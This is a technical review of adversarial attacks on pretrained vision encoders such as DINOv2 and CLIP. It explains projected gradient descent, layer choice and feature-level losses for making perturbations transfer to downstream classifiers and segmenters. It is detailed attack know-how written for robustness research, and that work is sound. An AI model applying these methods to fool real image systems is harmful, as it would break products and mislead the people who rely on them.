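# Which layers of a pretrained model make adversarial examples transfer

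## Adversarial examples, pretrained encoders and the layers inside them

An adversarial example is an image or other input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though a person would notice little or nothing. Early research studied single models doing single tasks. Developers of image software now often start from a pretrained encoder, a large network that turns an image into lists of numbers called features. They add a small head that turns the features into whatever the product needs, such as a label or a mask around each object. Anyone can download the encoder's weights, including an attacker. The question is which layer of a shared encoder the attacker should disturb to make all the products built on it fail.

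Developers often build different models from the same pretrained encoder. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) call this standard practice and show that one perturbation can fool many downstream models built from the same encoder. A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data for this kind of reuse. The image encoder DINOv3, released in August 2025, is a recent example. *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025) left its weights unchanged and trained only small heads to classify and segment CT scans. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) used an encoder from the same family in a system that controls a robot.

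### How an attacker makes an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs until AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255.

They also tested the altered images on networks other than the one they had attacked. Handwritten digits altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 100 units caused a 200-unit network to err on 6.6% of them. Digits altered to fool the 200-unit network caused the 100-unit network to err on 20.3%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. The ability of altered images to fool a network they were not made for is called transferability. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and uses it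 to try to fool a target model, which the attacker cannot inspect.

Most attacks in the layer experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out in the form that later work adopted:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

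The attacker computes the gradient of a loss $L$ with respect to the pixels of the current image $x^t$. This gives the direction to move each pixel value to make the model with weights $\theta$ do worse on the true answer $y$. The attacker then moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and clips the result to the perturbation budget $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes allowed around the original image $x$. For example, under a limit of 10 grey levels, a pixel value that began at 120 has to stay between 110 and 130. The attacker repeats these three steps, usually a few dozen times.

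Mądry and colleagues trusted PGD because its results were consistent. On two datasets of small images, they restarted it from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. However, the evidence from the restarts applies only to the model whose gradient the attacker has, and a perturbation that is close to optimal for that model may have little effect on others.

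$L$ can measure something other than error in the final answer. In an output-level attack, the attacker runs the image through the encoder and head and maximises the task loss. A feature attack instead maximises a measure of how far the encoder's features have moved at a chosen layer, so it needs neither the head nor a label. Choosing a layer to attack therefore means choosing where inside the network to compute $L$.

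### From patches to tokens to head

Nearly all the encoders in question are vision transformers, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language models. The network first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds a position embedding to record where the patch came from. It also puts a learned vector called the class token at the front of the list, and this token comes to summarise the whole image. In the Base size each token holds 768 numbers, so the 197 tokens hold 151,296 numbers in total.

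The list then passes through a stack of identical layers, 12 in the Base size, 24 in Large and 32 in Huge. Each layer does two things to the tokens $z_{\ell-1}$ that it receives:

$$z'_\ell=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_\ell=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell$$

Multi-head self-attention (MSA) lets each token take in information from every other token. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Layer normalization (LN) rescales the input to both. MSA and the MLP each add their output to the existing token values. These additions carry a disturbance at layer 3 forward, though layers 4 to 12 may amplify or suppress it.

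For classification, Dosovitskiy and colleagues feed the class token from the last layer to the head. To reuse the encoder for another task, they replace the old head with a new linear head that has one output per new class.

Some heads are more complex, which matters for the attacker. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) tested their encoder with several. One segmentation head used the patch tokens of the last layer, and a stronger one joined those of the last four. To estimate depth from a single photograph, they also joined tokens from layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of the Small and Base models. This cut the Base model's error on indoor scenes from 0.399 with the last layer alone to 0.362.

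Two recent papers give developers more reason to consider using earlier layers. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) trained a separate classifier on every layer of a DINOv2 Base encoder. Depending on the dataset, at least one earlier layer gave the right answer for 18% to 76% of the images that the last layer got wrong. Those figures are upper bounds, since a real system would have to identify which layer was right. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that intermediate layers of a supervised Base model become more useful the more the new images differ from the pretraining data. A head that takes its input from layer 6 does not depend on layers 7 to 12, so an attack aimed at layer 12 hurts it only to the extent that the perturbation also changes layer 6.

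### Three ways to pretrain an encoder

Models with the same architecture can be trained on different tasks, and the training task affects what each layer represents. The evidence on layers comes from three families of pretrained models.

The oldest pretraining method uses human labels. The developer trains the encoder and head together to name what is in each image, then keeps the encoder. The supervised encoders in the layer experiments come from *How to train your ViT?* by Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), who studied how data augmentation and regularisation substitute for more data. Later papers call these models AugReg.

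Self-supervised training uses no labels, and one of its two main branches is self-distillation. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which uses this method. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one image. Each turns its class token into a set of scores, and training pushes the student's scores $p_s$ towards the teacher's $p_t$ by minimising $-\sum p_t\log p_s$. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. DINOv2 adds a patch-level loss, which hides some patches from the student and trains its tokens at those positions to match those of the teacher, which receives the whole crop. DINOv2's pretraining set held 142 million curated images, and DINOv3's held about 1.7 billion.

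The other branch reconstructs missing pixels. The masked autoencoder (MAE) in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) drops a random 75% of the patches and encodes the rest. A small decoder, used only during pretraining, predicts the missing pixel values from the encoded patches. He and colleagues observed that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction and are less relevant to recognition. When they gave the decoder eight layers instead of one, so that it could do more of the reconstruction, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen encoder rose from 65.5% to 73.5%.

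The third family aligns images with text. CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million image–text pairs. Training raises the similarity between an image's vector and that of its own caption relative to the other captions in the batch. SigLIP, from *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), instead scores each pair of image and text vectors on its own and treats the score as a yes-or-no decision about whether the two belong together (equations in *BiCLIP*, 2026). Either encoder can classify an image without a trained head by comparing it with the text of each candidate label.

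The pretraining method also affects whether developers fine-tune the encoder. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs, the largest DINOv2 model reaches 86.5% accuracy with frozen weights and a linear head, and fine-tuning the whole encoder adds only two points. For MAE's Large model, fine-tuning raises accuracy from 73.5% to 84.9%. Developers who choose MAE therefore have a much stronger reason to fine-tune, which leaves the attacker facing an encoder whose weights differ from the pretrained ones.

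### What the attacker knows about the target

In the easiest case, the target keeps the same frozen encoder. The attacker knows every weight up to the head, but may know nothing about the head, the labels, the task or which layers the head uses. Pulfer and colleagues call this a white-box (full-access) setting because the attacker has full access to the encoder, though not to the complete product.

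A target that a developer has fine-tuned from the public encoder is harder to predict. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains small added matrices, which still alter the features. In *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the attacker has the pretrained encoder and the particular test image, but not the fine-tuned weights or any knowledge of the fine-tuning, and can only submit the finished image to the target. In the threat model of *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), the defender fully controls fine-tuning but has no control over pretraining.

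Having the test image gives the attacker an advantage. In some other attacks, the attacker lacks it and must build one universal pattern to lay over any image. Attacks also differ in their goals. Zheng and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, whereas *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) requires the specific wrong answer the attacker chose.

Finally, the target may use a different encoder altogether. The attacker then knows none of the encoder's weights, and the attack transfers only if the two networks share a weakness, which they often do not. In a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a basic iterative attack computed on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, fooled that network on 99.6% of images but a vision transformer on only 7.5%. Sharing other parts of the model does not seem to help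 much. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found limited transfer between different groups of vision encoders even when they fed the same language model.

### Measures and budgets

An attacker tries to lower a classifier's accuracy, which is the share of images it labels correctly. For segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, the attacker tries to lower the usual measure, mean intersection over union (mIoU). To compute mIoU, one divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions by the number in either region for each class, then averages over the classes.

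A higher attack success rate (ASR) means a more vulnerable model, but ASR needs more care to interpret. Zheng and colleagues define it as the share of errors over the entire test set, which includes images the model would have got wrong anyway. By that definition, a classifier with 96.3% clean accuracy has an ASR of 3.7% before any attack, and a weak classifier will look more vulnerable than it is.

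Papers also state their budgets in different units. A per-pixel limit such as 10/255 caps the change to any single colour value at 10 levels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead measures the average size of the change, and a higher figure means a smaller one:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\mathrm{RMS}}$$

MSE is the mean squared change, and RMS is its square root, in grey levels. At 40 dB the ratio inside the last logarithm is 100, so the RMS change is 2.55 levels. Pulfer and colleagues print this formula beside pixel values that run from 0 to 1, but 40 dB is attainable only if the values run from 0 to 255. A per-pixel limit sets a minimum PSNR. With a limit of 10 levels, the PSNR is about 28 dB if every value changes by the full 10, and higher if some change less.

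| Budget | Where it applies | RMS change in grey levels | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB target with a cap of 8/255 | main experiments of Pulfer and colleagues | 2.55 | 40 dB |
| 10/255 per pixel | Zheng and colleagues | at most 10 | at least 28.1 dB |
| 16/255 per pixel | benchmark of Wang and colleagues | at most 16 | at least 24.0 dB |

Because PGD moves every pixel value by the same amount at each step, it tends to use much of a per-pixel limit. An attack that uses all of a 10/255 limit makes a root-mean-square change almost four times as large as one held to 40 dB, and a layer that resists the smaller change may well not resist the larger one.

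## How an attack measures damage to internal features

Researchers have proposed several losses for feature attacks, which reward different kinds of change to a model's internal features. An attacker who picks a poor loss may wrongly conclude that a layer is hard to attack.

In the formulas below, $f_t$ is clean token $t$ at the attacked layer and $f'_t$ is the same token after the attack. $F$ and $F'$ are the flattened clean and attacked features, each formed by joining all of that layer's tokens end to end into one vector.

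### Losses based on size and losses based on direction

The simplest loss is Euclidean distance. Naseer and colleagues used it in 2018 in an attack called neural representation distortion (NRD), which maximises

$$\lVert F-F'\rVert_2$$

on one layer of VGG-16, an older convolutional network. This rewards any movement, whether the features grow, shrink or turn. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, adapted the attack to CLIP encoders by adding up the distances over all layers. Euclidean distance is still in use: the attacker in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* minimises the distance to the features of a chosen target image.

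In 2020, Lu and colleagues took another approach, dispersion reduction, which minimises the standard deviation of the attacked features, $\sigma(F')$. This loss is lowest when the features are all alike, so that nothing in the image stands out. Hu and colleagues used this attack as a baseline and found it weak. However, their paper puts a minus sign in front of the loss and then minimises it, which would increase the standard deviation. If their code has the same sign, their result is not evidence that dispersion reduction is weak.

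Ban and Dong's attack of 2022 maximises the length of the attacked feature vector at a shallow layer:

$$\lVert F'\rVert_2$$

This measure rewards strong activations of any kind. Like dispersion reduction, it doesn't require comparison with clean features. Ban and Dong used it to build universal patterns.

Cosine similarity ignores length and measures only direction. The attacker minimises

$$\cos(F,F')=\frac{F\cdot F'}{\lVert F\rVert\,\lVert F'\rVert}$$

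which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Zheng and colleagues compute the cosine separately for each token in the set $T$ and then take the average, which gives the average token cosine similarity (ATCS):

$$\mathrm{ATCS}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{f_t\cdot f'_t}{\lVert f_t\rVert\,\lVert f'_t\rVert}$$

The attacker minimises this too, although Zheng and colleagues write the update step with a plus sign, which would increase it. They also use ATCS to choose which layers to attack.

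Hu and colleagues arrived at almost the same loss in the same year and called it patch representation misalignment (PRM). It adds up the token cosines over every attacked layer $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRM}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\frac{f_{\ell,t}\cdot f'_{\ell,t}}{\lVert f_{\ell,t}\rVert\,\lVert f'_{\ell,t}\rVert}$$

At a single layer, PRM is ATCS multiplied by the number of tokens. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so the two attacks take identical steps despite this constant factor. In practice, they differ because Hu and colleagues attack all 12 layers of a Base encoder at once, while Zheng and colleagues attack the first layer alone or a group of four.

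All losses that compare clean with attacked features give the attacker no direction to follow when the two images are identical. Cosine similarity, for example, is then at its maximum, so its gradient is zero. Hu and Zheng and their colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the image before the first step.

### How one large token can hide damage to another

Suppose a layer has only two tokens, (10, 0) and (0, 1). One attack turns the second token into (1, 0), at right angles to its original direction. Another doubles the first token to (20, 0) and leaves the second unchanged. The two attacks rank very differently under different losses.

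| Loss | Attacker wants it | Clean | Second token turned | First token doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | higher | 0 | 1.41 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | lower | 4.21 | 4.21 | 8.53 |
| Feature norm | higher | 10.05 | 10.05 | 20.02 |
| Flattened cosine | lower | 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| ATCS | lower | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Half the tokens have lost their original direction in the first attack, yet the flattened cosine stays at 0.99. ATCS falls to 0.5. Writing the flattened cosine as a weighted sum of token cosines shows why:

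$$\cos(F,F')=\sum_t\frac{\lVert f_t\rVert\,\lVert f'_t\rVert}{\lVert F\rVert\,\lVert F'\rVert}\cos(f_t,f'_t)$$

In the flattened cosine, each token's weight depends on its length before and after the attack. Here the long token has a weight of 100/101 and the short one 1/101, so an attacker using this measure has almost no reason to disturb the short token. ATCS gives each token a weight of one half.

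Zheng and colleagues give a different reason for treating tokens separately. They argue that in a vector with as many dimensions as a flattened layer, cosine similarities between different samples converge to the same value, and that this should affect a single token less. But the argument applies best to random, unrelated vectors, and an image's features are closely related to those of its attacked copy. Unequal token lengths can cause the problem in any number of dimensions, including the two used here.

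The example also shows a weakness of Euclidean distance, which is about seven times as large for the doubling as for the turn. Doubling a token does limited harm in a vision transformer, because layer normalization gives attention and the MLP the same input as before. The doubling still has some effect, because what the layer adds to the token is now smaller relative to the token itself. But an attacker who maximises distance may use much of the perturbation budget on changes in length that the next layer mostly removes.

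Hu and colleagues also argue that in CLIP, a vector's direction encodes its meaning, at least in the final vector, because pretraining compares image and caption vectors by cosine similarity. They point out that an attacker who does not know the target's task cannot know which parts of the image it relies on, so damaging every patch is the safest choice.

### What the comparisons found

Hu and colleagues tested these arguments on open-vocabulary segmentation models, which label pixels with any class names a user supplies as text. The target models all use CLIP encoders, but of various designs. The attack disturbed all layers of a public CLIP encoder under a perturbation limit of 8/255, with 250 steps and random resizing of the image. This surrogate encoder was either a vision transformer or the convolutional network ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt has no tokens, so the attack treats the values at each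 image position as a token. The scores are mIoU on COCO-Stuff, a set of photographs with labelled pixels, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Target and its encoder | Clean | Euclidean | Flattened cosine | Token-by-token cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-Base | CAT-Seg, ViT-Base | 46.2 | 27.3 | 12.1 | 4.2 |
| CLIP ViT-Base | CAT-Seg, ViT-Large | 50.4 | 44.2 | 34.6 | 22.4 |
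| CLIP ViT-Base | FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-Large | 63.2 | 55.5 | 45.4 | 34.4 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-Large | CAT-Seg, ViT-Base | 46.2 | 39.1 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-Large | FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-Large | 63.2 | 19.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Changing from distance to cosine lowered mIoU on all seven targets, by a further 10 to 17 points with the vision transformer as surrogate and 12 to 29 points with ConvNeXt. Treating tokens separately lowered it by another 8 to 12 points with the vision transformer but by less than 2 with ConvNeXt. That would make sense if token vectors vary more in length in the vision transformer, but Hu and colleagues did not measure their lengths.

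The loss also has to cover the tokens that the target model uses. When Hu and colleagues applied PRM only to the vision transformer's class tokens, CAT-Seg with a Base encoder still had an mIoU of 22.2, compared with 4.2 when they attacked every token. CAT-Seg works from CLIP's patch features, so damage to the class token affects it only indirectly. The reverse problem could arise when ATCS is used against a classifier that uses only the class token, because that token is just one of the 197 in the loss. However, a perturbation that damages most patches will usually damage the class token too.

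Hu and colleagues tested whether the advantage of cosine similarity comes from CLIP's pretraining by replacing the surrogate with a vision transformer of the same architecture trained to classify ImageNet. The gap between the Euclidean attack and PRM shrank from 20–26 points to 4–11. They take this as a sign that training on image–text pairs makes direction more important.

The evidence for that explanation is indirect. Every target used a CLIP encoder, so the classifier also resembled the targets less than the CLIP surrogate did. Switching to the classifier weakened PRM far more than the Euclidean attack. Against CAT-Seg with a Large encoder, for example, the damage from PRM fell from 28 points to 13, while the damage from the Euclidean attack rose from 6 to 7. Direction may matter less in encoders trained on labels, or the better attack may simply gain more from a surrogate that resembles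 the target. Attacking targets built on the classification encoder would separate the two explanations.

Random resizing also affects the comparison. Without it, the Euclidean attack from the CLIP vision transformer left CAT-Seg with a Base encoder at 43.8, barely below its clean score of 46.2. Hu and colleagues report 11.2 for PRM without resizing, but six of the seven scores in that row match their scores for an attack on the last layer alone. One of the two rows probably contains a copying error, so the size of PRM's advantage without resizing is uncertain.

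Zheng and colleagues ran their own comparison on image classifiers, using Base encoders pretrained with MAE, DINO and AugReg as surrogates and fully fine-tuned versions of the same encoders as targets. They attacked layer 1 of MAE and layer 8 of the other two, with 10 steps. They compared ATCS with Euclidean distance, feature norm, flattened cosine and the dot product $F\cdot F'$, which an attacker can lower by shrinking the features as well as by rotating them. ATCS did best overall, but it beat flattened cosine only slightly, and not in every case. Feature norm did worst.

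This advantage looks much smaller than the 8 to 12 points in Hu and colleagues' experiment, though Zheng and colleagues present the comparison only as a chart. The difference in targets may explain the gap. A segmentation model labels every part of the image, so it can still correctly label any patch the attack barely damages, while a classifier can fail even if many patches are undamaged. The two experiments also differ in the encoder, the number of layers attacked and the number of steps, so this explanation is a guess.

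The poor result for feature norm does not contradict its use by Ban and Dong. Zheng and colleagues compute a new perturbation for each image, so they can compare it with that image's clean features. An attacker who builds one pattern for all images cannot tailor it to each one.

### Subtracting the average feature

Cosine similarity compares directions from the origin, so it can be high even for very different images if an encoder's features all lie far from the origin on the same side. For example, two images with features (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their values are opposite in the only coordinate that varies. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1.

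Pulfer and colleagues therefore compute the average feature vector $\mu$ over a sample of training images and subtract it from both vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\cos(z'-\mu,\;z-\mu)$$

Here $z$ is the clean feature vector and $z'$ is the attacked one. The attacker may combine the class token and the patch tokens in any way to form these vectors. The measured average over ImageNet images was far from zero in several of the Base and Large encoders tested, including DINO's Base model.

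They then attacked four Base encoders at 40 dB, with and without centring. The targets were linear classifiers on the same frozen encoders, scored by accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. MSN is a self-supervised encoder trained with masking and a teacher and student.

| Encoder | Clean | Attack without centring | Attack with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 85.0% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
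| DINOv2 | 90.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| MAE | 71.5% | 9.2% | 6.2% |
| MSN | 85.8% | 10.4% | 9.9% |

Centring helped every time, but only MAE gained more than half a point. DINO gained just 0.2 points even though its average is especially far from the origin, so the size of the offset does not predict the gain. The uncentred attack had already cut accuracy to about 10% or less, which left little room for improvement. Centring might matter more at a smaller budget or on a fine-tuned target.

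The formulas for ATCS and PRM do not subtract an average, so their raw values are hard to compare between encoders. If the tokens of unrelated images have a cosine similarity of 0.6 in one encoder and 0.1 in another, an ATCS of 0.3 indicates severe damage in the first and much milder damage in the second.

### Attacking attention instead of features

An attacker can also target the way tokens exchange information. In self-attention, each token produces three vectors, called its query, key and value. The layer compares the queries $Q$ with the keys $K$ to obtain the attention matrix

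$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the number of values in each key. Row $r$ lists how much token $r$ takes from the value vector of each token, and the entries in a row add up to 1.

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, minimise the overlap between the clean matrix $A$ and the attacked matrix $A'$ at the last layer:

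$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attn}}=\sum_{h}\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{r=2}^{N}\sum_{c=2}^{N}A_{h,r,c}\,A'_{h,r,c}$$

$N$ is the number of tokens, and $h$ indexes the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. Suppose a token's clean attention to three patches is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the attack changes it to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the overlap falls from 0.66 to 0.17, and the token now takes most of its information from the third patch, which previously had a weight of only 0.1.

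The attack combines the overlap with a second loss, the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked embeddings (the encoder's output vectors), and reweights the two at every step to make them equal in size. As printed, it minimises the distance as well as the overlap, which would pull the attacked embedding back towards its clean value. The embedding attack works well in the paper's tests, so the code presumably gives the distance the opposite sign.

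| Target and encoder | Budget | Measure | Clean | Attention only | Embedding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ViT-Base | 2/255 | ASR, higher is a stronger attack | – | 86.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Finding an image's caption, CLIP ViT-Base | 2/255 | ASR, higher is a stronger attack | – | 97.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Captioning with BLIP-2, CLIP ViT-Large | 8/255 | CIDEr caption score, lower is a stronger attack | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
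| Segmentation, DINOv2 Base | 8/255 | mIoU, lower is a stronger attack | 0.450 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| Depth estimation, DINOv2 Base | 8/255 | error, higher is a stronger attack | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.34 |

The embedding loss worked better for attacking classification and retrieval, and the attention loss worked better for attacking captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. Silva and colleagues attribute this to classification depending on an overall summary of the image, while segmentation depends on spatial relations between its parts.

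A more mechanical explanation may be that both sums in the formula start at 2, which leaves out the class token. In the last layer, attention between patches changes the output patch tokens but cannot change the class token, which depends only on its own row of the matrix. A classifier that uses the class token therefore fails only because the perturbation also disturbs other parts of the network. Including the class token's row in the loss would test this explanation.

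Silva and colleagues compared their attention loss with Euclidean distance, which did much worse than token-by-token cosine in Hu and colleagues' tests, so these results do not show that attacking attention works better than ATCS. The new loss also didn't help much when the target used another encoder. On caption retrieval, perturbations made with both losses on CLIP's vision transformer succeeded against a convolutional CLIP model for only 6.4% of images.

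Other attacks target different parts of the attention mechanism. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) uses a visible adversarial patch to move one token's key towards the cluster of queries, which draws the other tokens' attention to it. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) disturbs the value vectors in layers 14 to 17 of a CLIP encoder, using a universal pattern built from 200,000 ImageNet images and limited to 16/255.

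### Why centered kernel alignment is not used as an attack loss

Researchers who compare neural networks often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), so it might seem a natural measure of damage. To compute it, they run the same $N$ images through two networks and store the features as matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image. After subtracting the average of each column, they calculate

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

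where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when images that are similar to each other in one network are also similar in the other. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), for example, uses CKA to compare convolutional networks when assessing the risk of transferred attacks.

No published attack appears to use CKA as its loss. The most similar is the attack in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021), which uses kernel functions to move an image's features towards those of a target image. With a polynomial kernel, it beat earlier attacks, including one based on Euclidean distance, by 1.7% on average. *AnchorRep* (2026) uses CKA as a loss for defence. It trains a language model to minimise CKA with a second model, so that their representations differ and attacks made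 on one are less likely to work on the other.

An attacker with a single image cannot use CKA to measure this damage. *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (2023) notes that CKA is a statistic of a set of samples. With one image, subtracting the average leaves only zeros, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. With two images whose features differ, CKA is always 1, whatever the attack does.

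The attacker could get around this by treating the 197 tokens of one image as the samples, but CKA would still miss rotations of the feature space. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) notes that CKA stays near 1 if the whole space rotates, however low the cosine similarity falls. A frozen head depends on fixed directions, so a rotation that turned every token's feature vector at right angles to its original direction could ruin the head's output without changing CKA, whereas ATCS would fall to 0. An attacker who builds a universal pattern has a whole batch of images to use as samples but would face the same problem.

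## Attacks on internal features compared with attacks on the output

An attacker who maximises the classification loss of one network, the surrogate, can usually fool that network almost every time. The same images fool other networks much less often, because the perturbation relies on details of the surrogate that the other networks do not share. Researchers began attacking middle layers to get around this problem some years before anyone applied the idea to encoders such as DINOv2.

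### The Intermediate Level Attack

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, start with an output-level adversarial example $x'$ and strengthen its effect at one middle layer $\ell$. They record how $x'$ changes the features at that layer and use the change as a guide:

$$v=F_\ell(x')-F_\ell(x)$$

They then return to the clean image $x$ and search for a new image $x''$, within the same budget, that maximises the projection

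$$v\cdot\left(F_\ell(x'')-F_\ell(x)\right)$$

This is large when $x''$ moves the features a long way in roughly the direction of the guide.

A per-pixel limit stops the attacker from simply scaling up the perturbation in the image, but it doesn't directly limit the change at a middle layer, where two perturbations that look equally faint can have very different effects. Huang and colleagues reasoned that the output-level example points in a useful direction, though not the best one for fooling other networks, and that it is worth departing somewhat from that direction to get a much larger change at the middle layer. The output-level example also gives the attacker a direction to follow from the clean image, so the attack can start there without random noise.

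The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) combines an attack on the output with an attack on internal features. Its second stage uses only features, but the guide for that stage comes from a classification loss, so the attacker needs a classification head and a label, which an attack that minimises ATCS does not require.

The main tests used four convolutional classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.015 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 3.8 grey levels. For a fair comparison, the output-level attacks ran for 20 steps, while ILA used 10 steps to find the guide and 10 to maximise the projection. The table gives accuracy after the attack with ResNet18 as the surrogate. ILA attacked the output of the third of ResNet18's four groups of blocks, a layer that Huang and colleagues picked using only the surrogate.

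| Classifier | Basic iterative attack | With ILA | Attack with momentum | With ILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (the surrogate) | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| SENet18 | 44.4% | 27.5% | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8% | 27.7% | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% | 45.1% | 37.7% |

ILA lowered accuracy on every target but damaged the surrogate less. The same happened with SENet18 as the surrogate, though not with DenseNet121 or GoogLeNet. Evidently, some of what makes an attack strong on one network does not help against others.

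The size of ILA's gain depends heavily on the attack it is added to. Over the basic iterative attack, the gain was 17 to 23 points. Momentum, which averages gradients over successive steps so that the perturbation changes direction less erratically, had already achieved much of this alone, and ILA added only 3 to 7 points to it. On ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of about 15 grey levels, ILA also improved on a stronger output-level attack that randomly resizes the image at each step, cutting Inception-v4's accuracy from 50.2% to 26.7%. That comparison favours ILA somewhat, because it used the layer that had worked best on the target models.

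### Disruption in the surrogate and in the target

In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) pursued the harder goal of making the target model give a particular wrong label. For each chosen layer and class, they trained a small classifier that uses the surrogate's features at that layer to estimate the probability that the image belongs to the class. The attacker maximises the estimated probability of the wrong label at up to five layers at once, along with the distance between the clean and attacked features. Another version adds the surrogate's ordinary classification loss.

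They ran 75,000 attacks for each pair of networks on ImageNet, each with 10 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. These are the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Each cell gives the share of images the target got wrong, then the share it gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level, with momentum | 44.7% / 3.0% | 48.7% / 1.5% |
| Features at one layer | 90.3% / 19.4% | 86.6% / 13.6% |
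| Features at five layers | 94.2% / 38.6% | 92.7% / 31.0% |
| Features at five layers plus classification loss | 90.9% / 57.9% | 88.8% / 43.5% |

Adding the classification loss made the target model give the label the attacker wanted much more often, but made errors of any kind slightly less common. An attacker who only wanted the model to be wrong was therefore better off without it. The output-level attack may have been at a disadvantage on targeted errors, since 10 steps is very few for a targeted attack, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 in their benchmark. The gap in errors of any kind, where 10 steps is normal, is stronger evidence for attacking features.

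To explain these results, Inkawhich and colleagues measured how strongly each attack disrupted each layer of both networks, using 5,000 adversarial examples per attack. The output-level attack strongly disrupted the surrogate near its output, but had little effect on its early layers or on any layer of the target. The single-layer feature attack disrupted the middle of both networks much more, though it affected the surrogate more than the target. Its effect then fell sharply in the last few layers. Features that looked almost certain to belong to the wrong class halfway through the network did not always lead to that label at the output. Adding the classification loss increased disruption in the last layers, which fits its effect on targeted success.

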